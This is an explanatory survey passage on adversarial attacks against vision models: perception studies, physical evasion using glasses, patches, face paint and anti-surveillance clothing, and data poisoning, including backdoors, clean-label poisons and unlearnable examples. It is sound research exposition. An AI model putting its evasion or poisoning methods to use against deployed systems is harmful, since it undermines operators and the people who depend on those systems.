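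The same paper compares four attacks at an L∞ budget of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. They selected 84 per cent of the images from one attack, 54 per cent from another and about 30 per cent from each of the other two. Random selection would have given 50 per cent for each attack. Because every image was altered and participants had to select half of them, the figures rank the attacks but do not measure how visible each one is on its own. Even so, selection rates differed almost threefold between attacks with the same budget.

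Small studies also can't reliably show that a change is invisible. If ten viewers fail to spot it, ten may be too few to reveal a weak effect. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks not limited to a pixel budget, addresses this by setting a margin of imperceptibility in advance and calculating how many ratings a test needs. From more than 30,000 ratings, it reports early evidence that the attacks that fool models most often are not the ones people find hardest to see.

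### Screen, zoom and time

An app may display a photo at half its width by averaging each block of four pixels. This shrinks random noise of 8 brightness steps to about 4, because the ups and downs partly cancel out. Zooming in to full size brings back all 8 steps, so the same file can pass a visibility test on a phone and fail it on a large monitor. A blotchy perturbation shrinks much less, because neighbouring pixels change together.

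Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the eye's resolution falls off away from the centre of gaze, so a fine pattern at the edge of view has no effect on what a person perceives. They also observe that a small change in pixel values can look larger in the dark parts of an image.

Viewing time varies widely between studies. In one test by Zhang, Isola and colleagues, people saw a patch and then its distorted version for one second each, with a quarter of a second between them. They called 27.9 per cent of these pairs "the same". They would presumably have missed fewer distortions with both patches side by side and no time limit.

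Whether people notice a change also depends on what they know beforehand. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed 330 people an example of a clean image and a heavily perturbed one before asking them to judge others. Each series also included the clean version and four perturbed versions of the same picture, so participants could compare them from memory. Gilmer and colleagues write more generally that whether someone can tell an image from its original depends on how long they have to decide and whether they are motivated to look for differences.

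### Changes that sway people's choices

The usual assumption is that people see adversarial perturbations as irrelevant noise, if they see them at all. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with perturbations computed on ten networks, to which they added a layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. Each perturbation pushed an image towards another category, for instance from cat to dog, with changes of up to 32 brightness steps in the main test.

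In one experiment, thirty-eight people sat 61 centimetres from a screen in a dimmed room. An image about 15 centimetres wide appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns, and they had to choose between two labels for the image. As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept the amount and texture of the noise the same but broke its alignment with the picture. On networks that had not been used to design the perturbations, the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of labels, while the upright ones succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time.

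People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but weaker for spiders and snakes. A further test used slightly larger changes, of up to 40 steps, and offered two labels that were both wrong. For example, participants might have to label an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" as either a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted label more often than chance in all three groups of images.

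Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made these perturbations large enough to notice on the screen, though viewers with unlimited time could generally still tell what the picture showed. They reject the idea that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. Anything that changes a person's answer has changed what the person perceives, so that definition would make an adversarial example for humans impossible.

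*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to much smaller changes. Its first experiment has the same basic design, perturbation size and participant numbers as the one by Elsayed and colleagues, so it does not count as a separate replication. The new evidence comes from experiments with perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 brightness steps and no time limit, each with nearly 400 participants recruited online. Participants saw two versions of the same photo with different perturbations and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example, even if the photo showed an omelette.

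In all of these experiments, people tended to choose in the direction of the perturbation, and the effect grew with the budget. When the two images were perturbed towards different wrong categories, participants' choices matched the perturbation on 52 per cent of trials at a budget of 2, compared with 85.3 per cent for a neural network not used to create the perturbations. The human figure is only two percentage points above chance, but it is statistically reliable because there were so many participants.

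Whether a perturbation of two brightness steps is imperceptible depends on the standard. A single viewer who made 50 such choices would be expected to get 26 right instead of 25, which looks like guessing. The change is therefore probably imperceptible if that means one person can't detect it, but not if it means the change has no effect on anybody's judgement. The forced choice between near-identical images also brings out influences that ordinary viewing may hide. When participants labelled single images, they made few errors even at a budget of 16. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that somebody could use such perturbations to make a politician look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

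A related dispute shows how much results depend on the task. Zhou and Firestone argue in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can anticipate the labels machines will give to adversarial images, including ones that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues reply in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement between people and machines is weak and varies across people and images. When they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers, agreement fell to near chance. Many of the images were conspicuously odd, so this dispute is less relevant to faint perturbations than the paired-choice experiments are.

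### Do attackers need invisible changes?

Gilmer and colleagues question whether attackers need to meet such a demanding standard. They set out a range of constraints on the attacker. Under the strictest, the attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that people can't detect. A looser constraint requires only that the change preserve the content. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or add a wide border to get past a copyright filter. The viewers can see the change, but they want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate it as long as they can follow the fight.

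Other attackers have no original input to stay close to. A banned visitor who must get past both a face recogniser and security guards can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of input non-suspicious. A spammer can send any message that delivers the advertisement, and a malware author can use any file that still runs. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition is among the least constrained attackers and can present whatever works, because nobody else is watching.

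Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need undetectable changes and found no compelling example. Yet well over fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who starts from a random image and may change it only slightly. The papers often mentioned altered stop signs as a danger to self-driving cars, but knocking the sign over is easier and more reliable. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, and some proposed defences made this easier by increasing the model's error rate on such images.

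A leading defence for models that classify handwritten digits was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. In tests, an attack that could change only background pixels, but by any amount, left the digits readable and reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well. This attack needed no knowledge of the model's weights, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

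The paper concedes that a less noticeable attack has advantages, since it is easier to deny and may keep working for longer before anyone discovers it. But the change doesn't have to be invisible, because an attacker who can't make an undetectable change can still use a more visible one.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, dissents on two points. He defends work on small perturbations as basic research into neural networks, and thinks this work may later matter for security. He also argues that a model that makes mistakes on a larger share of possible inputs isn't necessarily easier to attack, because security depends more on whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. For example, images with gradient-sign perturbations make up a tiny share of all possible images, but an attacker can produce them at will.

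Sharif and colleagues put more weight on going unnoticed, arguing that adversarial examples are dangerous because people don't recognise them as attacks. If airport staff notice that a traveller is wearing a disguise, for example, they can detain the person. The example is persuasive, but it supports a weaker requirement than imperceptibility. The staff have no undisguised face for comparison, so the disguise only has to look ordinary. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* likewise calls imperceptibility crucial for practical attacks "that must remain unnoticed", which leaves open how many attacks those are. People who alter their own portraits for privacy have a separate reason to keep the change faint, since they have to be willing to post the result.

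## Visible modifications such as glasses, stickers, make-up and clothing

People who post portraits can edit the files first, but someone walking past a camera can only change their own appearance, using objects, paint or light. These physical attacks are nearly always visible, mostly because a faint change would be lost before the image reached a model.

### Why a physical change has to be strong

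Printers reproduce colours imprecisely, and lighting changes them further. The camera then slightly blurs and compresses the image. A perturbation of 8 brightness steps is smaller than many of these changes, so little of it would survive. Distance also removes fine detail. If a person 170 centimetres tall is 170 pixels tall in the image, each pixel covers about a centimetre of clothing, and any finer pattern blends into a flat colour.

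Attackers also control only part of the scene. A digital attack can adjust every pixel, including the wall behind the subject, but a pair of glasses covers a small part of the face. In the linear model described earlier, only the pixels that the attacker can reach now contribute to the change in the score. If the region holds 6.5 per cent of the pixels and its weights are typical, the budget ε has to be about 15 times as large for the same effect. Eight brightness steps become about 123, nearly half the range from black to white. (An attacker can do somewhat better by picking a region with large weights.)

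### Averaging over viewing conditions

A pattern that fools a model in one photograph may fail as soon as the wearer turns. Researchers therefore search for a pattern that works well on average over many conditions. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, credit this method to a 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues and call it the standard way to make physical attacks. Its name is expectation over transformation, and a general version of the objective is

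minimise over p: average over x and t of L(f(A(p, x, t))) + λ₁ · TV(p) + λ₂ · NP(p)

Here p is the pattern, x is a photo of a scene, and t is a randomly drawn set of conditions, such as distance, angle and brightness. A(p, x, t) is the scene with the pattern added under those conditions, and f is the model. L is a loss that falls as the model gets closer to the error the attacker wants. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it makes the pattern smoother. NP measures how far each colour is from the nearest printable one. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two terms.

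Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 from straight ahead but 3 from each of four other angles, while a second has a loss of 1 from all five. The first is better in a single frontal photograph, but its average loss is 2.42, against 1 for the second, so the search selects the second. Averaging over many conditions favours large, bold shapes, because fine detail rarely stays visible in enough of those conditions to lower the average loss.

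The average covers only the sampled conditions, and real ones can be worse. Clothing, for example, folds as its wearer moves. VentureBeat reports on an "adversarial" T-shirt whose designers accounted for this folding. They claimed success rates of up to 79 per cent in digital tests and 63 per cent in physical tests against YOLOv2, an object detector from the popular YOLO family.

### From printed glasses to a patch that hides people

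Several experiments between 2016 and 2019 showed that such attacks could work in the physical world. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and three colleagues printed patterns on glossy paper and fixed them to eyeglass frames. The frames covered about 6.5 per cent of the face image. In one test, a network misidentified a male researcher wearing the frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88 per cent of images.

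The researchers knew the weights of the networks they attacked, and those networks had to distinguish between only 10 or 143 people. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) add in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* that the person and the camera stayed in fixed positions under ideal light. The experiments with glasses proved that a wearable attack was possible, but not that it would work for somebody walking through a station.

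In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a round, brightly coloured sticker to fool image classifiers, without trying to keep the image close to an original. They optimised the sticker over many scenes, positions and sizes so that an attacker could place it without knowing what else would be in view. A classifier labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. With the sticker next to the banana, it labelled the photo "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. The banana was still in plain sight, but the classifier could return only one label for the whole scene, and the sticker influenced that label more than the banana did.

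Road signs were a harder test because the camera moves. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. The classifier classified the sign as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photo and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. Both figures come from giving pictures of the sign to a classifier, and a classifier is only one component of a self-driving car.

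To find the people in a scene, a surveillance camera's detector draws boxes around possible objects, scores each box and discards those with low scores. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 centimetres square that lowered the score of the box around whoever held it. When they added the patch digitally to test photos, YOLOv2 found about 26 per cent of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise it still found about 87 per cent, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. They also demonstrated a printed version on camera. The World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019) described the patch as something to print out and hang around one's neck, and *Make:* (2020), a magazine for hobbyists, reported seeing shirts with the design at a fair in Shenzhen.

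### Attacks without an original image

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) took the looser approach further in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, which proposed a contest. Defenders build a model that tells birds from bicycles, and attackers may submit any image whose content human judges agree on unanimously. The image may be a new photograph from an odd angle, a drawing or a heavily edited picture, and needn't resemble anything in a dataset. An attacker wins if the model confidently gives the wrong answer.

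Under a rule that allows visible changes, human judges only have to agree on what an altered image shows, without comparing it with the original. This suits physical attacks, which often have no original, and it falls near the permissive end of the range of constraints set out by Gilmer and colleagues. The rule is harder to apply to face recognition. Judges can usually agree that a picture shows a bird, but they may not know the person in a portrait, or may fail to recognise a friend under heavy face paint. The right answer then comes from a record of who stood in front of the camera.

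### Imperceptible, inconspicuous or openly visible

People can see an inconspicuous change, unlike an imperceptible one, but they don't take it as a sign of tampering. They recognise an openly visible change as odd or as a disguise. Whether people can perceive a change at all depends on their eyesight and the display, while a visible change is inconspicuous if it fits what they expect in a particular place.

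Writers easily confuse inconspicuous changes with invisible ones. In *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, Price previews a talk about clothing patterns meant to defeat face recognition. She writes that a bystander would find nothing unusual about the printed fabric, which makes it inconspicuous, but a few lines later she calls the method "human-invisible", although anyone standing next to the wearer can see the print. SwRI, a research institute in Texas, gives a clearer example of an inconspicuous change. Its engineers suggest that a pattern disguised as an advertisement on the back of a bus could make a collision-avoidance system detect a harmless shopping bag instead of the bus. Passers-by would see the pattern but take it for an ordinary advertisement.

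Make-up can fall into either visible category. A little extra shading around the eyes passes for ordinary make-up, while broad stripes across the face are openly visible in an office. Borsukiewicz and colleagues mention military use because the same stripes would attract less attention on a soldier. *Make:* describes the clown-like face paint worn by fans of the band Insane Clown Posse, which can confuse standard face recognition but would not stand out at one of the band's festivals.

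Some hats emit light that cameras pick up but people can't see. *Omni-Angle Assault* (2025) describes a hat with ultraviolet emitters and calls the attack invisible. Freethink's *The anti-facial recognition fashion statement* describes a cap that projects infrared light onto the wearer's face. In both cases, the change to the face may be imperceptible even in person. The hat itself is visible, and it is inconspicuous only if the emitters look like part of a normal hat.

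A colour filter may change every pixel of a photo, and people can easily see the effect beside the original, but it is inconspicuous because they usually take it for ordinary editing. The filtered photo is also an adversarial example in the broad sense if somebody chose the filter to make a model err, but not if they chose it because they liked the colours, even if the model makes the same mistake.

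A garment can also change from inconspicuous to visibly modified. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a black T-shirt with heat-sensitive dyes. The shirt looks ordinary until the wearer switches on a heating unit, which brings out the adversarial pattern.

CV Dazzle, a project by the artist Adam Harvey, uses striking make-up and hairstyles to keep software from finding a face. It is named after dazzle camouflage, the zigzag patterns painted on First World War ships. Early face detectors looked for typical arrangements of light and dark, such as eyes darker than the cheeks below them. Make-up that reversed the contrast, or hair that covered the bridge of the nose, disrupted these arrangements. This is evasion, even if no program computed the design, because it changes the input to a detector that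 has already been trained.

According to the CV Dazzle website, nobody can design or judge a look without knowing which algorithm it has to defeat. A style that beat an early detector may therefore do nothing against a current one. Harvey says that HyperFace, his later fabric pattern of false faces, works as a decoy against one old detection method, Viola-Jones, but doesn't make the wearer invisible to face recognition.

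### Stripes and chevrons on real faces

Borsukiewicz and colleagues revisited face paint in March 2026 with modern networks and a more systematic search. They wanted one pattern that worked on any face and that people could paint on themselves without special equipment, so they limited the search to stripes and chevrons, described by their colours, width and angle. No stripe could be narrower than one sixteenth of the image, because finer ones are impractical to paint.

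The researchers' program laid a pattern over portraits at 40 per cent opacity, compared the network's embeddings of the painted and unpainted faces, and adjusted the pattern to make the embeddings less similar. They ran this search on four networks and tested the most promising designs on ten. Seven were convolutional networks, which analyse an image starting from small neighbouring areas, and three were vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly.

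Flat overlays don't follow the shape of a face, so the researchers next used an image generator to paint the patterns onto 92 photos of 32 people. The generator, accessed through ChatGPT, was a diffusion model, which creates pictures by gradually removing noise. As a check, they also had it regenerate the faces without paint, and recognition remained accurate. Finally, they painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photos of them, with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances.

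The table gives the share of comparisons in which each network still recognised the person, using the most effective pattern.

| Network | Type | Generated paint | Real paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | Convolutional | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | Convolutional | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| IResNet50 (SFace, synthetic faces) | Convolutional | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| IResNet50 (IDiff-Face, synthetic faces) | Convolutional | 36.5% | 78.7% |
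| IResNet50 (Glint360K) | Convolutional | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | Convolutional | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| IResNet18 | Convolutional | 16.8% | 97.2% |
| TransFace | Transformer | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| SwinFace | Transformer | 48.7% | 94.1% |
| EdgeFace | Transformer | 44.2% | 94.4% |

Without paint, the networks recognised the volunteers 99.5 per cent of the time, and a random pattern reduced this to 94.9 per cent. Optimised designs reduced it further, to an average of 26.2 per cent with simulated paint but only to 80.2 per cent with real paint. Part of the difference between simulated and real paint may come from the photos, since each volunteer posed for all of theirs on the same day and in consistent light, which makes recognition easy.

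Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers resist the paint much better than convolutional networks. The three transformers averaged about 93 per cent recognition on real faces, compared with 75 per cent for the seven convolutional networks. But two convolutional networks, IResNet18 and IResNet100, had the highest scores on real faces, so network type can't be the whole explanation. Training data probably matters too. FaceNet and the networks trained on synthetic faces were the easiest to fool.

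The results also suggest that the simulation generally ranks patterns and networks correctly, even though it exaggerates the effect. It put the three painted patterns in the right order. But IResNet100 was one of the networks that the generated paint fooled most often, and one of the hardest to fool with real paint, so the simulation alone is not a reliable guide for choosing a pattern against a particular system.

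The paint did lower similarity scores towards the threshold below which a system stops reporting a match, so an attempt that narrowly failed could succeed against a stricter threshold. Several volunteers said that they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing it. Freethink, by contrast, says that the colour of make-up doesn't affect phones that map the face with infrared dots. The volunteers' reports are anecdotal, and failing to unlock a phone is weaker evidence of evasion than escaping a search, because a phone also refuses access whenever it is unsure.

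Petrelli and colleagues asked designers to come up with ways to avoid recognition without considering how the software works. The designers produced 120 ideas and tested 50 of them on a live system, where 19 worked. The researchers turned these into seven disguises and tested them on 14 people who walked through a corridor, a hall and a control gate. Recognition was poor in the corridor and hall, so the larger study, with 39 people, used only the gate. If a camera is badly placed, a disguise may appear to work when recognition would have failed without it.

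### Clothing on sale in 2026

Anti-surveillance clothing attracted much attention in 2026, but most of the evidence for it came from the people selling it. The best-known project is noRecognition, by the security researcher Bill Swearingen. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a program that tests a pattern against detection software, changes it if the software still finds the object, and tries again. Swearingen reports about 31 million such tests and says the program has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried. In August he had a patterned car driven past a Flock camera, a brand many American police forces use, and said the pattern worked.

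Defeating 11 algorithms could mean one pattern that beats them all or a different pattern for each. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says that he has beaten every model he has tested, but is still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once". A shirt can fit only a limited number of patterns, and its wearer doesn't know which model each camera uses. Beating the same type of network that a commercial system uses also doesn't show that a pattern beats the system itself, because the company may have trained its network on different data.

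hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand account of the project's research, reports that in a simulation, a detector taken from a commercial camera missed people in full patterned clothing in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7 per cent. Surveillance cameras record many frames a second, and one detection may be enough. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance of escaping ten in a row would be under 1 per cent. Successive frames are similar, so the real chance is probably higher, but a 61.7 per cent success rate per picture is still far from reliable. According to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, the project had still raised more than $130,000 from buyers by the end of August.

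Independent tests are few and small. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter wore clothing from several brands and walked past a home security camera set to send an alert whenever it detected a human. The camera sent no alert when she wore any of the garments from AntiAI Clothing or any of the four products from Yelo Pomelo. A second program, which detects body poses, still found her. She compared the products with walking past unprotected, not with ordinary clothes of the same size and shape, so it is unclear how much the patterns themselves contributed.

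In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes holding up a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert and watching the word "PERSON" vanish from a screen. The camera was Weckert's own and ran YOLO, the software he had designed the pattern against. Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin, but says he can't claim it works on them because the police won't reveal their algorithm.

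These demonstrations mostly concern detecting a person rather than identifying one. A person detector looks for a human body in the frame, while a face recogniser works from the face alone. A system can run a face detector on the whole frame without finding the body first, and a shirt leaves the face uncovered. In the Mozilla Foundation's test, the patterned garments avoided the human alert. Glasses called Reflectacles, which interfere with infrared light, did not avoid it but stopped an iPhone from recognising the wearer.

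The distinction between detecting bodies and detecting faces may also explain a dispute over knitwear from the Italian brand Cap_able. The company tests its knitwear with YOLO, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Biometric Update quotes NtechLab, which sells face recognition, as saying that its software detected every face in Cap_able's video. NtechLab has an interest in that result, but both companies could be right, since Cap_able tested body detection and NtechLab tested face detection.

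Glasses that defeat face recognition on one device can still fail against other systems. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases*, a newsletter article, cites a test by the news site 404 Media of Zenni's infrared-blocking lenses. The lenses stopped Face ID from unlocking a phone, but an ordinary daylight photo of the wearer could still be matched in a face database.

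Hiding from a person detector can still be useful on its own. The cameras that worry Weckert can report somebody lying on the ground or loitering without identifying them. A homeless person could avoid that alert if the software didn't detect a body.

### When nobody is watching

Long and colleagues argue that adversarial patches are difficult to use in practice because they are conspicuous, and the magazine Make: warned in 2020 that people attract more attention with most such disguises than without them. This is a serious objection wherever staff watch people directly, such as at a border gate. Bright clothing is also easy to describe and remember, so a guard could follow its wearer from one screen to the next without software.

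Many other cameras have nobody watching them. TechSpot notes that automated systems process far more video than people could review, and the software largely decides what a person sees. Petrelli and colleagues report that in Britain a police officer has to verify a face match before anybody acts on it. An officer would probably notice that a man in garish glasses isn't the actress in the reference photo. But if the software fails to recognise the man, the officer has no match to check. A visible modification is therefore a bigger problem for somebody impersonating another person than for somebody avoiding a match.

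TechSpot points out that the wearer still appears in the recording. An investigator who already knows when and where to look can find them by eye, and the operator can run newer software on the stored video. Borsukiewicz and colleagues accept that covering the face usually gives simpler and stronger anonymity, but present their paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive. Some designers partly intend their clothing to attract attention. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* quotes Nicole Scheller, co-founder of the German brand Urban Privacy, who says that such fashion raises awareness "because it is so eye-catching".

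Uncertainty about the software is a stronger reason not to rely on these products. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that the clothing is "mostly security theater", meaning that it appears to protect the wearer but does little. He argues that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing, and that even a tested design may stop working when the software changes. The wearer would get no warning, because a camera gives no visible sign that it has recognised somebody.

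Weckert plans to release a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. Swearingen keeps his strongest designs off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them, according to Fast Company Middle East. But once someone wears a design in front of their cameras, the operators can get pictures of it anyway.

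## How data poisoning differs from evasion

Data poisoning changes the model itself, so the model can make mistakes even on inputs that nobody has altered. An evasion attack does not change the model, whether it uses faint noise or a printed shirt.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

The search for an evasion attack has one level. The weights θ stay fixed, and the attacker looks for the change δ to an image x, with correct label y, that raises the loss L most:

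maximise over δ: L(F(x + δ; θ), y)

A poisoner has to plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write this as a problem with two levels:

maximise over δ: the average of L(F(x; θ(δ)), y) over new images x

where θ(δ) minimises Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The lower line describes ordinary training, in which the operator fits the network F to the altered training images xᵢ + δᵢ. The resulting weights θ(δ) depend on the alterations. The upper line expresses the poisoner's aim, a high loss on new, unperturbed images.

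For some simple models, a poisoner can solve the lower line exactly. For a neural network, the poisoner would have to trace the effect of each small adjustment through the whole training run, then train again and repeat. Fowl and colleagues call this intractable, and practical attacks on neural networks solve an easier problem instead of the two-level one.

Barreno and colleagues proposed dividing the two kinds of attack in 2006, calling them "causative" and "exploratory". According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a causative attack is meant to undermine learning and may alter both training and test data, while an exploratory attack affects only test data. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) adds that the taxonomy also sorts attacks by how specific they are and by what kind of security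 they violate. It does not sort them by visibility. "Exploratory" is a wider term than "evasion", because it also covers attempts to extract private information from a trained model.

Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks in the NIST glossary as those "in which an adversary interferes with a model during its training stage". They call an attack data poisoning when the adversary "controls part of the training data", and model poisoning when the adversary tampers with the training process or the weights directly. "Part of" is a little narrow, since many recent experiments alter every training image.

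### Six training values and one test value

Both attacks are simple to work through by hand on a nearest-mean classifier, which averages the training values of each class and gives a new value the label of the closer average. Suppose class A has the training values 1, 2 and 3, and class B has 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 2 and 8, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 5. The classifier correctly labels a new value of 6, which belongs to B.

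| | Average of A | Average of B | Boundary | What happens to the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 8 | 5 | Labelled B, correctly |
| Evasion | 2 | 8 | 5 | The attacker moves it to 4.9, and the classifier labels it A |
| Poisoning | 4.5 | 8 | 6.25 | Nobody alters it, and the classifier labels it A |

The evader moves the test value by 1.1 but doesn't change the boundary, so the classifier still labels the next unaltered 6 correctly. The poisoner adds 2.5 to each class A value before training, which makes those values 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 and raises the boundary to 6.25. Every later B value between 5 and 6.25 gets the wrong label.

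This example has both levels of the optimisation. Computing the averages is the training, and the poisoner chooses the amount s to add to every A value. The boundary then falls at 5 + s/2, so s must be above 2 for the 6 to be misread. A poisoner who controls only one of the three A values has a harder task, because moving that value by d raises the boundary by only d/6. The poisoner would have to move the 3 past 9, beyond every value in class B, where anyone looking for odd entries would find it.

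The poisoned classifier labels all six of its training values correctly, so an operator can't detect the problem from its score on the training data. It also labels 7, 8 and 9 correctly. The operator would notice the problem only by testing the classifier on trustworthy values near the boundary.

### Access, reach and repair

The example carries over to larger models in most respects.

| | Evasion | Data poisoning |
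|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | An input to a trained model | Data that a model learns from |
| When the change takes effect | When the model reads that input | After training or an update, on later inputs |
| Access needed | Control over the input, plus the model's weights, its answers or a surrogate | A way to get altered data into the training set, often plus a surrogate |
| Inputs affected | The altered ones | From one chosen input to nearly all, usually unaltered |
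| Persistence | The model stays as it was | The damage lasts until someone repairs or retrains the model |
| Remedies | Training that makes the model tolerate small changes | Screening the data, training that limits the influence of bad examples, retraining on clean data |

The row on persistence needs a qualification. An evasion attack doesn't change the model, but it exploits an existing weakness that remains afterwards, so a sticker that works today may work again tomorrow.

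Opinions have shifted on how easily attackers can access training data. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks* treats causative attacks as preventable, since operators can curate and secure their training data, and considers exploratory attacks more common. This view is reasonable for a company that collects its own data, but less convincing for one that trains on material from the web, where anybody can publish a picture. Vassilev and colleagues still consider poisoning difficult in the real world, but cite work showing that someone with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training.

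Several real poisoning attacks targeted systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users poisoned it in less than 24 hours of conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later messages would get through. Attackers also submitted near-copies of one family of ransomware through a virus-sharing platform, causing the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. In a spam filter that keeps learning, the same e-mail can be a test input when it arrives and training data the next day.

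Several remedies for poisoning rely on most of the data being sound. One method that Vassilev and colleagues describe adds each training example in turn and discards it if the model's accuracy falls. Another splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. Suppose 51 models vote 41 to 10 for the correct label. Each altered example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, and changing the result takes at least 16 altered examples. Neither method helps much if somebody has altered all the data.

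### Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning

The upper line of the two-level problem depends on what kind of errors the poisoner wants. Availability poisoning aims for a high loss on inputs in general, so that the model becomes useless. Fowl and colleagues write down this version. Operators can often detect it by tracking the model's accuracy, though Vassilev and colleagues point out that operators would prefer to discover it before paying for the training.

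In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change the model's output on only one input or a handful, such as the photos of one person. Accuracy on other inputs barely changes, which makes the attack much harder to notice.

Backdoor poisoning causes errors only on inputs that contain a trigger, like the white square mentioned earlier. In BadNets, the first attack of this kind (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier learnt to connect the patch with that class. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data.

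### When somebody checks the training data

The simplest way to poison a classifier is to change the labels on its training images without altering the images themselves. A photo of a dog labelled "cat" has a perturbation of zero, yet anyone who looks at the photo and its label together will see the mistake. The size of the pixel change therefore can't be used to judge whether a checker would notice this kind of poisoning.

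In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware, where attackers can submit a file to a shared database but antivirus software labels it. The definition doesn't require the change to be invisible.

An imperceptible change helps a poisoner when a person assigns or checks the labels. For an altered picture of a dog to enter the dataset labeled "dog", it must still look like a dog, and heavy static might lead the checker to discard it. A picture with only a faint perturbation gets past the checker with the correct label. Vassilev and colleagues say that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that also change labels, but rely on weaker assumptions about what the attacker can do.

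Many poisons are visible. An early attack on spam filters, which Vassilev and colleagues trace to 2008, added long runs of words from legitimate e-mails to messages that the filter would learn from as spam. The filter then treated those words as signs of spam and blocked genuine mail. Anyone who opened one of the messages would see the added words. The patches in BadNets were also visible, and other researchers have poisoned face recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Someone checking the training data would see the sunglasses but have no reason to remove a portrait because of them.

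Whether a visible poison succeeds depends mostly on whether anyone inspects the training data. Fowl and colleagues observe that training data is increasingly collected without human supervision.

### Data that leaves a model nothing to learn

People who object to the use of their photos for training can protect the photos by poisoning them. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known method, which produces the "unlearnable" photos mentioned earlier.

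The idea follows from how training works. With the usual loss, −ln p for a correct label with probability p, each image pushes the score of that label upwards with a strength of 1 − p. An image with p at 0.10 pushes with a strength of 0.9, but one with p at 0.99 pushes with only 0.01. If noise can bring p close to 1 before the model has learnt what the image shows, the image hardly changes the weights. Huang and colleagues call this error-minimising noise and find it by solving

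minimise over θ: the average of [minimum over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)], with every |δ| at most ε

They alternate between training a surrogate for a few steps and adjusting the noise on each image to lower the surrogate's loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos in ten classes, each round has 10 training steps and then 20 adjustments to each image's noise. They stop when the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1 per cent of the noisy images. Each adjustment is the gradient-sign step from earlier with a minus sign, so it lowers the loss instead of raising it.

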